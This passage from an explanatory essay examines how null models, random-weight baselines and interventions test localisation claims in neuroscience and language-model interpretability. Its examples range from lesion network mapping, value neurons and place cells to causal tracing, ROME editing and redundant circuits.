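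Some of the confusion came from how researchers had described the method. Fox conceded that his group had never published a clear "methodological cookbook" and that readers could easily miss the importance of specificity and validation tests. Marvin Petersen, who uses the method at University Medical Center Utrecht, said that the statistics had become more rigorous over the years but researchers hadn't always made the changes explicit in their papers.

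### Comparing real lesions with moved ones

Both sides have also compared the maps with null models, in which the lesions are placed at random. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had usable lesion data for 78 published maps. Only eight of these differed significantly from maps of synthetic lesions, even at a lenient threshold, and seven passed a second test, which moved the lesions but kept their distribution among the brain's main networks.

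The critics are reluctant to recommend such tests as a fix. They argue that random lesions nearly always produce similar maps, so the tests don't cover a meaningful range of alternatives. But a narrow range of chance results isn't necessarily a problem, because it makes a map that differs from them easier to detect.

Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash proposed a test in a comment in the same journal, *Null models for lesion network mapping* (2026). Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a test that they describe as similar in concept in a May preprint, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each lesion to a random place, preserving its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions, and then made a new map. They repeated this 10,000 times. At every voxel, they compared the share of real lesions connected to it with the share of moved lesions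 connected to it.

This replaces the fixed 75% threshold with a separate threshold for each voxel. If a voxel in the insula is connected to 80% of the real lesions but typically to 78% of the moved ones, its connection to the real lesions is unremarkable. A poorly connected voxel might be connected to 50% of the real lesions but to 20% of the moved ones, which would be better evidence of a link with the symptom. The fixed threshold would keep the first voxel and discard the second.

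The team required a corrected p value below 0.0001, so with 10,000 repetitions, a voxel passed only if none of the moved sets matched its real value. The test linked lesions that impaired vision to the visual cortex and a part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. It linked amnesia to the hippocampus and cingulate cortex, and stuttering to the putamen, a deep structure that helps to control movement. No voxels passed for 100 synthetic lesions, for 100 lesions from mixed disorders, or for migraine. The migraine data included only 11 sites of reduced grey matter, so that result may reflect too little data as well as the absence of a network. The main results do not include the same test for addiction, one of the critics' most prominent examples.

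Cui and colleagues also tried the method on a problem with a known answer. They started from the places that earlier experiments had found active in language, movement and social tasks, and recovered the expected networks. So the method can preserve information about location when the input contains it. This is an easier test than finding an unknown network from scattered lesions, because the starting points were already mostly in the right places.

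Their other proposal is to contrast closely related conditions instead of a large mixture of controls. They compared patients who were unaware of their paralysis with patients who were unaware of their blindness, and removed the part that both groups' maps shared. The remaining parts lay in motor areas for the first group and visual areas for the second, while the shared part included an area of the cingulate cortex linked with body awareness. But the first group's lesions had also caused paralysis and the second group's had caused blindness, so the differences between the maps may reflect these disabilities and not the patients' unawareness of them.

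The same procedure reduced the correlations between three maps of working memory from between 0.71 and 0.80 to zero. Removing the shared part was bound to make the maps less alike, so the reduction alone is not evidence of specificity. The match between the remaining regions and the tasks, such as the fusiform face area for remembering faces, is stronger evidence. However, the correlations with independent maps were modest, from 0.13 to 0.33.

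### Whether the network adds to the lesion

Even if a map passes these tests, it may only reflect where the lesions were. Damage to the visual pathway impairs vision, and the visual pathway is connected to the visual cortex, so a map that highlights the visual cortex adds little information beyond the lesion locations. The network would be more informative if it predicted symptoms better than the lesion locations do.

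The evidence is mixed on how well lesion network mapping predicts patients' difficulties. In 2020 Salvalaggio and colleagues found that lesion location predicted stroke patients' difficulties well, while connections inferred from healthy people's scans predicted them poorly. Cohen, Ferguson and Fox disputed that conclusion in *Lesion network mapping predicts post-stroke behavioural deficits and improves localization* (2021). Aaron Boes, who helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that his laboratory often finds that the networks improve prediction in new samples.

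Fox argues that the most important test is whether the maps help patients, which several trials are examining. A successful trial would matter to patients, but it might not show that the map is correct, because stimulating a highly connected region could relieve anxiety or depression even if the lesion data had contributed nothing to the choice of region. To test the localisation, researchers would have to compare the proposed target with one chosen from the row sums alone. Van den Heuvel and colleagues urge a thorough reassessment before doctors replace established stimulation sites with new ones from these maps.

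## Testing the method where the function is absent: value neurons, place cells and untrained networks

Critics of lesion network mapping gave the method invented lesions that had caused no symptoms, and still got networks much like the published ones. Researchers can test any localisation method similarly, by running the full analysis on a system that lacks the function and seeing how often the analysis finds the function anyway. The dead salmon was such a system for brain imaging. For single brain cells, researchers have used simulated neurons and recordings from unrelated experiments, and for language models they use networks with random weights.

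### Neurons that seem to encode value

Suppose a rat chooses again and again between two arms of a maze, each of which gives water with its own probability. A popular theory holds that the rat's brain keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect from each choice, called its action value. In the usual model, Q-learning, the value Q of the chosen action changes after every trial:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α(R − Q(old)).

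R is 1 if the rat gets a reward and 0 if not, and α sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.1, a reward raises the value of the chosen action from 0.50 to 0.55. The value of the other action stays the same.

Researchers estimate both values from the animal's choices and rewards, then test whether a neuron's spike count (the number of electrical pulses it fires in a trial) varies with them. If the count is significantly related to exactly one of the two values, they classify the cell as an action-value neuron. In several prominent studies of the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward, researchers classified 10% to 40% of the recorded neurons as action-value neurons.

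Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the test to simulated neurons that had nothing to do with value. Each neuron's firing rate took a small random step on every trial, regardless of choice or reward. With two tests at the 5% level, about 9.5% of these neurons should pass by chance (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), but 42% passed. The test also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so a laboratory that got this figure could not have known from it which kind of neuron it had recorded.

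The researchers got similar results when they paired recordings from real neurons with values from unrelated, simulated sessions. The test classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which were not choosing anything. It also classified 43% of neurons from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, as action-value neurons. These came from rats that had been learning from rewards, but not from the rewards in the simulation.

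### Why slow drift looks like value

The standard test treats every trial as independent. But action values change slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates also drift slowly, so neighbouring trials provide largely the same evidence. Suppose both stay near one level for 18 trials at a time. A session of 180 trials then contains only about ten independent comparisons, and a correlation should have to exceed 0.63 to reach p < 0.05. The standard test instead uses the threshold for 180 comparisons, which is about 0.15. Two unrelated series of this kind would pass it about two times in three, though the randomness of real spike counts lowers the rate. Smooth brain maps correlate by chance for the same reason, since neighbouring places have similar values.

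When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein lengthened the experiment by doubling the number of blocks (runs of trials with fixed reward probabilities), the share of neurons wrongly identified as value neurons did not fall. For randomly drifting neurons, that share should even rise in a longer experiment, because the test's threshold falls as trials accumulate.

Two earlier teams had noticed the danger and tried to avoid it. One shuffled each neuron's spike counts within blocks to make comparison data, and the other added the neuron's recent spike counts to the regression. Both methods still classified too many unrelated neurons as value neurons. Shuffling, for example, removes any drift within a block from the comparison data, so drift in the real data still counts as evidence of value.

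Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from many other sessions. A real value neuron should follow the values of its own session better than those of other sessions, whereas a neuron whose activity drifts correlates highly with all of them. In simulations, the test identified 29% of the true value neurons, and about 10% of the drifting neurons also passed, as expected by chance. When they applied it to basal ganglia recordings in which an earlier study had reported value neurons, the share of neurons classified as value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. They used a threshold of p < 0.01, at which about 2% would pass by chance.

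The new test's lower sensitivity may explain some of that drop, but in the simulations the test missed only about a third of the true value neurons that the standard test had found. In the recordings, the share fell by almost nine tenths. The researchers concluded that nobody had yet shown that the striatum has value neurons, not that it has none.

They also described a problem unrelated to drift. An animal can learn without estimating values, by directly adjusting its probability of choosing each action (its policy). The researchers simulated such a learner with neurons that encoded only this probability, and the test classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing left tends to rise with the estimated value of left and fall with that of right, so these neurons are related to both values. Because of noise, often only one of the two relationships is statistically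 significant. If each had an independent 50% chance of being significant, exactly one would be significant in half of the neurons, and the test would classify all of those as action-value neurons.

### The reply from the value-neuron researchers

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, re-examined their own earlier recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus of rats. They first simulated unrelated neurons with about as much drift as the real ones. Just over 10% of these passed the standard test, compared with the 5% expected under their definition. The test therefore did pass too many unrelated neurons, but far fewer than 42%. This comparison may understate the problem, though, because they matched the simulated neurons to the real ones by the correlation between consecutive trials. In their simulation, the correlation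 between firing rates ten trials apart is only about 0.11 (0.8¹⁰), and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had identified drift over tens of trials as the main danger.

Shin and colleagues then used four stricter tests, and about 5% of the simulated neurons passed each one. Two of the tests replaced the rat's behaviour with behaviour from other real sessions or from simulated ones. The other two kept the behaviour and replaced the neural data by splitting each neuron's record into waves of different frequencies, shifting the waves at random and adding them up again. This preserves the amount of drift but breaks any link with the task.

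Three of the four tests detected more action-value neurons than chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth, a comparison with other real sessions that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had proposed, detected somewhat fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argued that this comparison may be too strict for their experiment. The better arm switched sides with each block of about 40 trials, so the values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A true value neuron would therefore also follow the values of other sessions, which raises the threshold it has to pass.

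The two teams reanalysed different recordings, so each could be right about its own. The reply gives good evidence that action values can be read from many areas, but little evidence for neurons devoted to them. Most of the neurons that varied with an action value also varied with the sum of the two values, their difference or both. At most 22.7% of the action-value neurons in any area responded to an action value alone.

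In a more recent experiment, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while mice performed a choice task, recorded 5,109 units in the striatum and concluded that the stimulation was enough to create value signals in some of them. They still estimated the values with a Q-learning model, so a control for slow drift matters there as well.

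### Place cells in networks that recognise objects

A place cell fires when an animal is in a particular spot, a head-direction cell when it faces a particular way, and a border cell when it is near a wall. These cells are found in and around the hippocampus, and many neuroscientists think they make up an internal map. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for units that respond in the same ways in artificial networks designed to recognise objects in photographs.

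They built a virtual laboratory and collected views in 24 directions from each of 289 positions. They fed these 6,936 pictures to several networks, some trained on photographs and some with random weights, and applied published criteria for the three cell types to every unit. Many units met the criteria, even in untrained networks, and many of these were tuned to both place and direction. Simple decoders could also use the networks' activations to recover the viewer's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall.

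The likely reason is that the view changes only a little between nearby positions. Even without training in navigation, a network that gives similar activations for similar pictures will have many units whose activity varies smoothly across the room, and some of these will peak in one area.

Luo and colleagues then removed the units that best matched each cell type and fitted new decoders to the rest. Decoding barely worsened, even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights worsened decoding more, but it was still possible. They concluded that these cell types have no privileged role in spatial cognition.

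The removals show that the place-like units were not the only source of information about position. They do not show whether such units would matter for navigation, or whether an animal needs its place cells, because the networks never had to navigate and each new decoder could use the remaining units.

eLife published three reviewers' reports with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. One reviewer found the argument convincing but asked why it left out grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points. The other two thought the claims about brains went too far. They pointed out that spatial cells in rodents persist in the dark, where a purely visual network would have no input. When experimenters move a landmark, head-direction cells shift together, including those for directions facing away from it, which independent detectors of visual features should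 not do. One reviewer added that researchers who describe a null model must also show that real recordings are no better than it predicts.

Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering an alternative that researchers should rule out before giving a new cell type a special role, not proposing a model of the brain. This more modest argument is persuasive, because meeting the usual criteria is weak evidence that a cell serves navigation if units in a random network meet them too. The experiments with darkness and moved landmarks are stronger evidence, because an explanation based on vision alone predicts different results. One reviewer noted that "place cell" describes when a cell fires and need not imply what it is for.

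### Comparing a trained language model with random copies

In interpretability, researchers can make an untrained copy of the very network they are studying by keeping its architecture and drawing new random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test based on such copies. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and give each a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. The p value is

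p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of scoring best among the B + 1 networks. This is why the formula adds one to both numbers, and why p can never be zero. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p value is 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network must beat all 20 to reach p < 0.05, because a single equal score gives 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random networks, the smallest value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and up to four of them can match the trained network (5/101 is 0.0495).

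Researchers need more random networks if they test many layers and correct for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction for the 12 layers of a standard BERT model, an early language model from Google, would require p ≤ 0.0042 in each layer. They would therefore need at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with this test, each using 100 random networks. One was on sentiment, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probes did far better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not distinguishable from those of the random networks at any layer. At the usual 5% significance level, this means at least five of the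 100 random networks did at least as well as the trained one.

A random network can do this because it still gives different words different activations. "Awful" and "wonderful" affect the average activation differently, and the probe can learn from the labelled sentences which differences go with bad reviews, so the network itself doesn't need to encode sentiment. However, the trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have detected a difference there.

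The researchers trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations for individual tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers did better than the random networks. Much of this information is in the word itself, since "the", for example, is nearly always a determiner, but a word such as "run" can be a noun or a verb depending on the context.

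In the last experiment, the researchers used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to repeat part of a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark on whether language models contain a map of the world. They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. This time they kept the model's embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above them.

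The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45). Parts of names may give a clue to the region, as "-shire" does for England. The figure fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations. When random networks differ little from one another, even a small advantage amounts to many standard deviations, so this difference does not show that the trained layers added much geographic information. The trained model does encode location beyond what is in the embeddings, but a researcher who compared its last layer only with guessing would credit the layers with information that the embeddings already contained.

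### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

The same doubt applies to sparse autoencoders, because researchers often judge them by whether people can name the features they find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders also produce apparently interpretable features from transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights. A feature that is active only on the word "Paris", for example, is easy to name, but even a random network represents that word differently from others, just as it represents "awful" differently from "wonderful". Being able to name a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the concept.

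The result does not make every feature of a trained model meaningless. A feature that responds to descriptions of Paris in several languages, even when the name is absent, would be much harder to explain by the input words alone. Researchers could also test whether changing the feature alters the model's answers as its label predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites other work in which sparse autoencoders often failed to generalise to new data, and lists random baselines and cross-validation among the proposed remedies. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of data could differ in their individual features, although the broader sets of directions they covered were reproducible. Researchers may therefore be able to trust a group of features more than any single feature in it.

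### Choosing a null model

A random network is only one possible comparison. Each null model preserves some properties of the original and destroys others, so each answers a different question:

| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The match between texts and labels | Does the probe do better than chance? |
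| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input texts | Everything the network learned | Did training make the property easier to read? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The architecture and the learned token vectors | What the layers learned | Do the layers add to what the embeddings contain? |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activation vectors | The role of individual units | Are particular neurons special, or would any set of axes do? |
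| A partly trained network | What the network learned early | What it learned later | Did the property appear late in training? |

Suppose two units have activations (1, 0) for a harmful request and (0, 0) for a harmless one, so that the first looks like a neuron for harm. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into about (0.71, 0.71), so both units now respond equally to the harmful request. But a linear probe can give each unit a weight of 0.71 and recover the original value of 1. Rotation is therefore a useful test of claims about single neurons but not of claims that some direction carries the information, because a linear probe will find the direction equally well after the rotation.

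A null model must also preserve whatever might cause a false result. Shuffling all the trials in a study of value neurons would remove from the null model the slow drift that makes unrelated neurons look significant, so nearly any drifting neuron would seem better than chance. Shuffling the labels in a study of language models sets a similarly lenient test. A result that beats shuffled labels shows that the texts and labels are related, which hardly anyone doubts for film reviews, but not that the network did more than pass the words on.

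The choice of baseline can matter a lot. Suppose a probe for parts of speech is right 90% of the time on a trained network and 80% of the time on a randomly initialised one, while always guessing the most common part of speech is right 30% of the time. The probe on the trained network beats guessing by 60 percentage points, but only 10 of those points are due to training. A paper that reported only the comparison with guessing would make the effect of training look six times as large as it was.

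If the trained network had also scored 80%, it would still contain information about parts of speech, since a probe could read them from both networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about the BERT layers that failed the test, and suggests testing a property that a linear probe cannot read from the tokens alone. The test may also miss a small difference between the networks if the probes have too few sentences.

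Even if a probe decodes a property more accurately from a trained network than from any randomly initialised copy, the network may not use that property. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and probe accuracy poorly predicted how much a model's behaviour depended on a property.

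## Removing or altering a part: a microprocessor and facts in language models

Researchers test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read from it by altering the part that holds the information and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. The simplest alteration is a hard intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this as fixing a variable at a constant value, in place of the rule that normally sets it, while leaving all the other rules in force. For example, a neuron that normally takes its value from the layer below might be held at zero whatever the input.

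Removing or altering a part gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it breaks any link that runs through a common cause. If a dog barks whenever the doorbell rings, for example, muzzling the dog shows that the barking doesn't cause the ringing, because the bell still rings.

An intervention can show that a part makes a difference without showing what the part does. Geiger and colleagues point out that in one sense researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a language model, since they have all its weights and can calculate the effect of any change. But they lack a simpler description that is true to those facts. An experiment on a computer chip shows that a long list of parts whose removal causes harm is not yet such a description.

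### The Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a near-identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers understand it completely, from its transistors up to the circuits that add numbers and the registers that store them. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of one animal.

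They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385, or 11%, stopped one or two games. Jonas said in a podcast interview that "3% or so" of the transistors mattered for only one game, which would be about 100 transistors (quoted in SelfAwarePatterns, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, 2017).

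A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might call some of these the Donkey Kong transistors. That name would be wrong even though the measurements were correct. Each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two digits, whichever game is running. Removing it stops any game whose code needs that operation. It looks specific to Donkey Kong only because the other two games don't need the operation.

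The name therefore depends on the choice of games. If 30% of all games need an operation, and games differ independently, the chance that exactly one of three needs it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44%. The chance that none of ten further games needs it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the transistor's apparent specificity would almost certainly disappear in a larger test. The claim that the dACC is selective for pain was open to the same objection, because it depended on which alternatives the researchers had compared with pain.

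The experiment tested only whether each game started, because the simulator was too slow to run a game for long and had no working controls. Removing a transistor that Donkey Kong needs only when the player jumps would therefore have counted as having no effect.

Recording from the chip without disabling anything was no more informative. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and related this to the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, as some cells in the visual system are. Yet the researchers knew that the tuned transistors shown in the paper had no direct connection with brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the processor's activity and the image on the screen change between stages of a game.

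### Whether a chip is a fair test

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, who called the comparison of chip and brain "provocative, but misleading". He argued that evolution has made brains highly specialised and that a brain has no program separate from its hardware. Brains also have far more redundancy than a processor, so other circuits can take over when one fails.

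SelfAwarePatterns objects that the experiment confuses two levels of description. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, and the games are programs that run on it. A fairer test would check whether the damaged chip could still add, compare, store and retrieve numbers. Damage to a particular part of the brain often causes a particular loss, which would be surprising if brains resembled general-purpose processors.

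This objection is a good reason not to conclude that lesion studies never work. Jonas and Kording themselves accept that a large mammalian brain is far more specialised than the chip. They suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation, because the loss of an adding circuit would then have shown up as a failure to add. But neuroscientists rarely know in advance which tasks isolate a single operation. Remembering a face or choosing between gambles may require as many operations as starting Donkey Kong does.

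They also suggest that removing a larger piece, such as the entire graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour. They regard this as only the first step, since knowing where a function is does not explain how the system performs it. Sejnowski's point about redundancy makes the chip a poor model of the brain, but it does not make brain lesions any easier to interpret. If other circuits can take over, a lesion may have little effect even though the damaged part normally performs the function.

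### Double dissociation

Damage to a system can impair one task and spare another even when both depend on the same resource. Suppose that task X needs 80% of the resource and task Y needs only 50%. Damage that reduces the resource to 60% will impair X and spare Y, although no part of the system is devoted to X. No amount of damage to this resource could impair Y and spare X. Lesion researchers therefore use double dissociation as a standard check. If a second patient loses Y but keeps X, the two tasks must differ in more than how much of this one resource they need.

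A double dissociation between X and Y can occur even if the brain has no separate module for each. A blister on one part of the hand may stop an athlete throwing the javelin but not putting the shot, while a blister on another part does the reverse. Yet both events use nearly the whole body, and neither part of the hand is dedicated to either event. Separate modules are therefore only one possible explanation, which researchers have to compare with others.

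The 6502 microprocessor is an even plainer counterexample. Removing one transistor stops Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and removing another does the opposite. This dissociation shows that each game depends on some part of the chip that the other can run without. It does not show that the chip contains separate machinery for the two games, as the usual rule would imply.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, examined whether five language models separate formal skills, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts, as the brain appears to separate language from reasoning. They chose five tasks of each kind and found a circuit for every task. A circuit is a small part of the network, usually no more than 5% of it, that can still perform the task when the researchers ablate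 the rest.

They first measured how much the circuits overlapped. One measure divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number found in at least one of them. If each has 100 connections and they share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 11%. The formal circuits overlapped little with one another, so the result gave no sign of a single language system. The formal circuits also overlapped little with the functional ones, which on its own might have looked like a division between language and thought.

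The researchers got a different result when they tested each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits performed better on other formal tasks than on functional tasks, while functional circuits performed better on other functional tasks. Circuits with few connections in common can therefore do similar work. Without the comparisons among formal tasks, the researchers could have mistaken differences that exist between any two circuits for a division between two kinds of ability.

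### Tracing a fact through a language model

The best-known attempts to locate knowledge in language models concern single facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Dai and colleagues (2022) searched BERT for "knowledge neurons". They gave the model sentences with a missing word and estimated how much each neuron contributed to predicting the right word. They kept the neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact, about four per fact on average. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right word by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%.

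Meng and colleagues (2022) used a different method, causal tracing, on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", the method works as follows:

1. Run the model normally, save every activation, and note the probability of "Seattle". Suppose it is 60%.
2. Run the model again, but add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability falls to, say, 5%. The difference of 55 percentage points is the total effect.
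3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the activations at one layer and one token position to their values from the normal run, then let the model finish. If the probability rises to 35%, the indirect effect of that place is 30 points.
4. Do this for every layer and position, and average the results over many facts.

Over about 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 points. The strongest single place was the last token of the subject at layer 15, where the average indirect effect was 8.7 points, nearly half the total. Further tests suggested that this effect came from the feed-forward sublayers there, which process each position separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that these sublayers store facts about the subject and that attention later carries the answer to the end of the sentence. They also developed an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one middle layer so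 that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. The edits worked well, and many readers took this as confirmation that the facts were stored where the tracing had found the strongest effects.

### Editing where the fact is not

Hase and colleagues (2023) tested that inference. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should succeed most often at the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, then edited them at various layers.

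For ROME edits at layer 6, a commonly edited layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. Contrary to expectation, edits there were, if anything, slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there. Edits within the usual range of layers also changed many facts whose largest tracing effects were well outside it.

Some layers were better to edit than others for nearly all facts, and the layer alone predicted most of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results hardly improved the prediction. Hase and colleagues then tried versions of the editing task that were closer to tracing. In the most favourable version, they edited the model to produce the true answer even when the subject was noisy. Layer and tracing results together still explained only about 3% more of the variation than the layer alone did.

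Someone who trusts tracing can reply that it was never a guide to editing. Tracing follows information through the activations while the model recalls a fact, whereas an edit changes weights and may override whatever the model recalled. This defence is reasonable, but if an edit can succeed where the fact is not stored, then ROME's success is no longer evidence that the fact was stored where Meng and colleagues edited it.

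Niu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the located parts held knowledge. They applied the same methods to grammar, including the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, and located neurons and layers for it, as others had for facts. Changing the neurons altered the probabilities of the model's answers, but often too little to change which answer was most probable. ROME's edits often failed to carry over when the researchers reversed the statement of a fact or replaced a word with a synonym. They concluded that the knowledge-neuron account is at best an oversimplification, and that feed-forward weights store patterns that do not amount to knowledge.

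The grammar result shows that the method will find influential neurons for many regularities in text, so finding some for a fact is weak evidence of a special store of knowledge. The original neurons may still play a part in recalling facts. The poor transfer of edits counts more strongly against such a store. A person who learns that the Space Needle has moved to Paris will also know that it is no longer in Seattle and will recognise it under another description. An edit that works for only one wording may have attached a new answer to that phrase without changing the rest of what the model represents about the landmark.

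*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the more general criticism that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. It calls this problem non-identifiability. The indirect effect in causal tracing has one correct value, because the researchers have specified both the model and the intervention. The claim that the mechanism is located where the effect is large goes beyond that measurement, and the same measurements may fit several such claims.

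### Damage that spreads

Interventions can mislead partly because removing one part disturbs others. The standard example is the zebra finch study by Otchy and colleagues (2015) mentioned earlier, in which silencing a region stopped the song but permanent damage to the region disrupted the song only briefly.

To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a downstream circuit produces song when its input is at least 10. It receives a song pattern of strength 8 from one source and a constant background of 4 from the region being studied. Silencing the region reduces the input to 8, and the song stops. If the circuit then becomes more sensitive over several days and needs an input of only 6, the song returns even though the region is still silenced. The region had helped the circuit reach its threshold but contributed nothing to the content of the song.

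Permanent damage to a brain region may hide its role, since another region might learn to do its work. Recovery alone therefore can't prove that the lost region had no role in the function. Jonas and Kording mention such plasticity as a further difficulty in interpreting lesions.

Damage also spreads through a language model, although a model with fixed weights doesn't recover over several days. Hanna and colleagues explain that setting a unit to zero can disrupt the model because real activations are seldom zero. Later layers then receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, and may fail for that reason alone. For example, if a unit's activation is always between 5 and 7 and rises by one when the subject of a sentence is plural, zero is a value outside the range the network was trained on, rather than one that means "singular" or "no information".

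Replacing the activation with its average, say 5.5, is less disruptive, but the average can still be unusual in a particular context. Copying the activation from another real input largely avoids the problem for that unit, because the network does produce that value. The noise in causal tracing raises a similar concern, because it creates a vector that no real word has. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work which found that the results of restoring activations can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and measure the output.

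### Parts that compensate

The opposite error occurs when other parts make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to remember, during a short delay, which movement to make. The activity of neurons in a motor area on each side of the brain predicted the movement during the delay. When the researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity quickly returned to its normal course. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended.

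An experimenter who had silenced only one side might have concluded that uninterrupted activity in this area was unimportant for the plan. The full results indicate that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Only silencing both sides together could show that they share this function.

Similarly, Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that when researchers ablate attention heads in language models, later components partly compensate, by different amounts on different inputs. Other researchers call this the hydra effect. If a head normally adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer and later components add an extra 1.4 once it is gone, the measured loss is only 0.6. That figure is correct for the effect of removing the head, but it understates what the head contributes when present. Ranking heads by the damage their removal causes may therefore put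 a minor head with no backup above a major one that later components can compensate for.

Removing the chip's transistors one at a time has the same limitation. Some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal left the games running may have been idle, while others may have had a substitute, and this method cannot distinguish the two.

### Two pathways to the same output

The *Dead Salmons* paper works through the smallest system in which this problem arises. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1:

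A = X, B = X, Y = A or B.

The system always gives Y = X, and either part alone would be enough.

Suppose researchers want to find the circuit responsible for this behaviour. The usual test is to keep a candidate circuit, set everything outside it to 0 and check whether the output is still correct. If they keep only A, then B is 0 and Y = A = X. If they keep only B, then A is 0 and Y = B = X. Both circuits give the correct output for every input. Keeping both A and B changes nothing, so {A, B} also passes. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0. If X is 1 half the time, it is wrong half the time.

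Three explanations therefore fit equally well, but each locates the function differently. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only complete description, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Nothing can break the tie, because A and B are interchangeable. Two research teams could publish minimal circuits that both pass the test but share no parts.

To separate the candidates, the researchers have to set a part to 1 when the input is 0. In the real system, setting A to 1 makes the output 1. A supporter of {B} must predict that the output will stay at 0, because on that account A plays no role. Setting B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way:

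| Input and intervention | Real output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. Setting A to 1 gives it the value it would have had on a different input, so this is the simplest form of the patching experiment. Removing only A from the full system is also informative if the researchers ask what each account predicts. The output doesn't change, which contradicts the claim that A alone is responsible for it. But someone who removed A, put it back and then removed B would see no effect either time, and might wrongly conclude that neither part matters.

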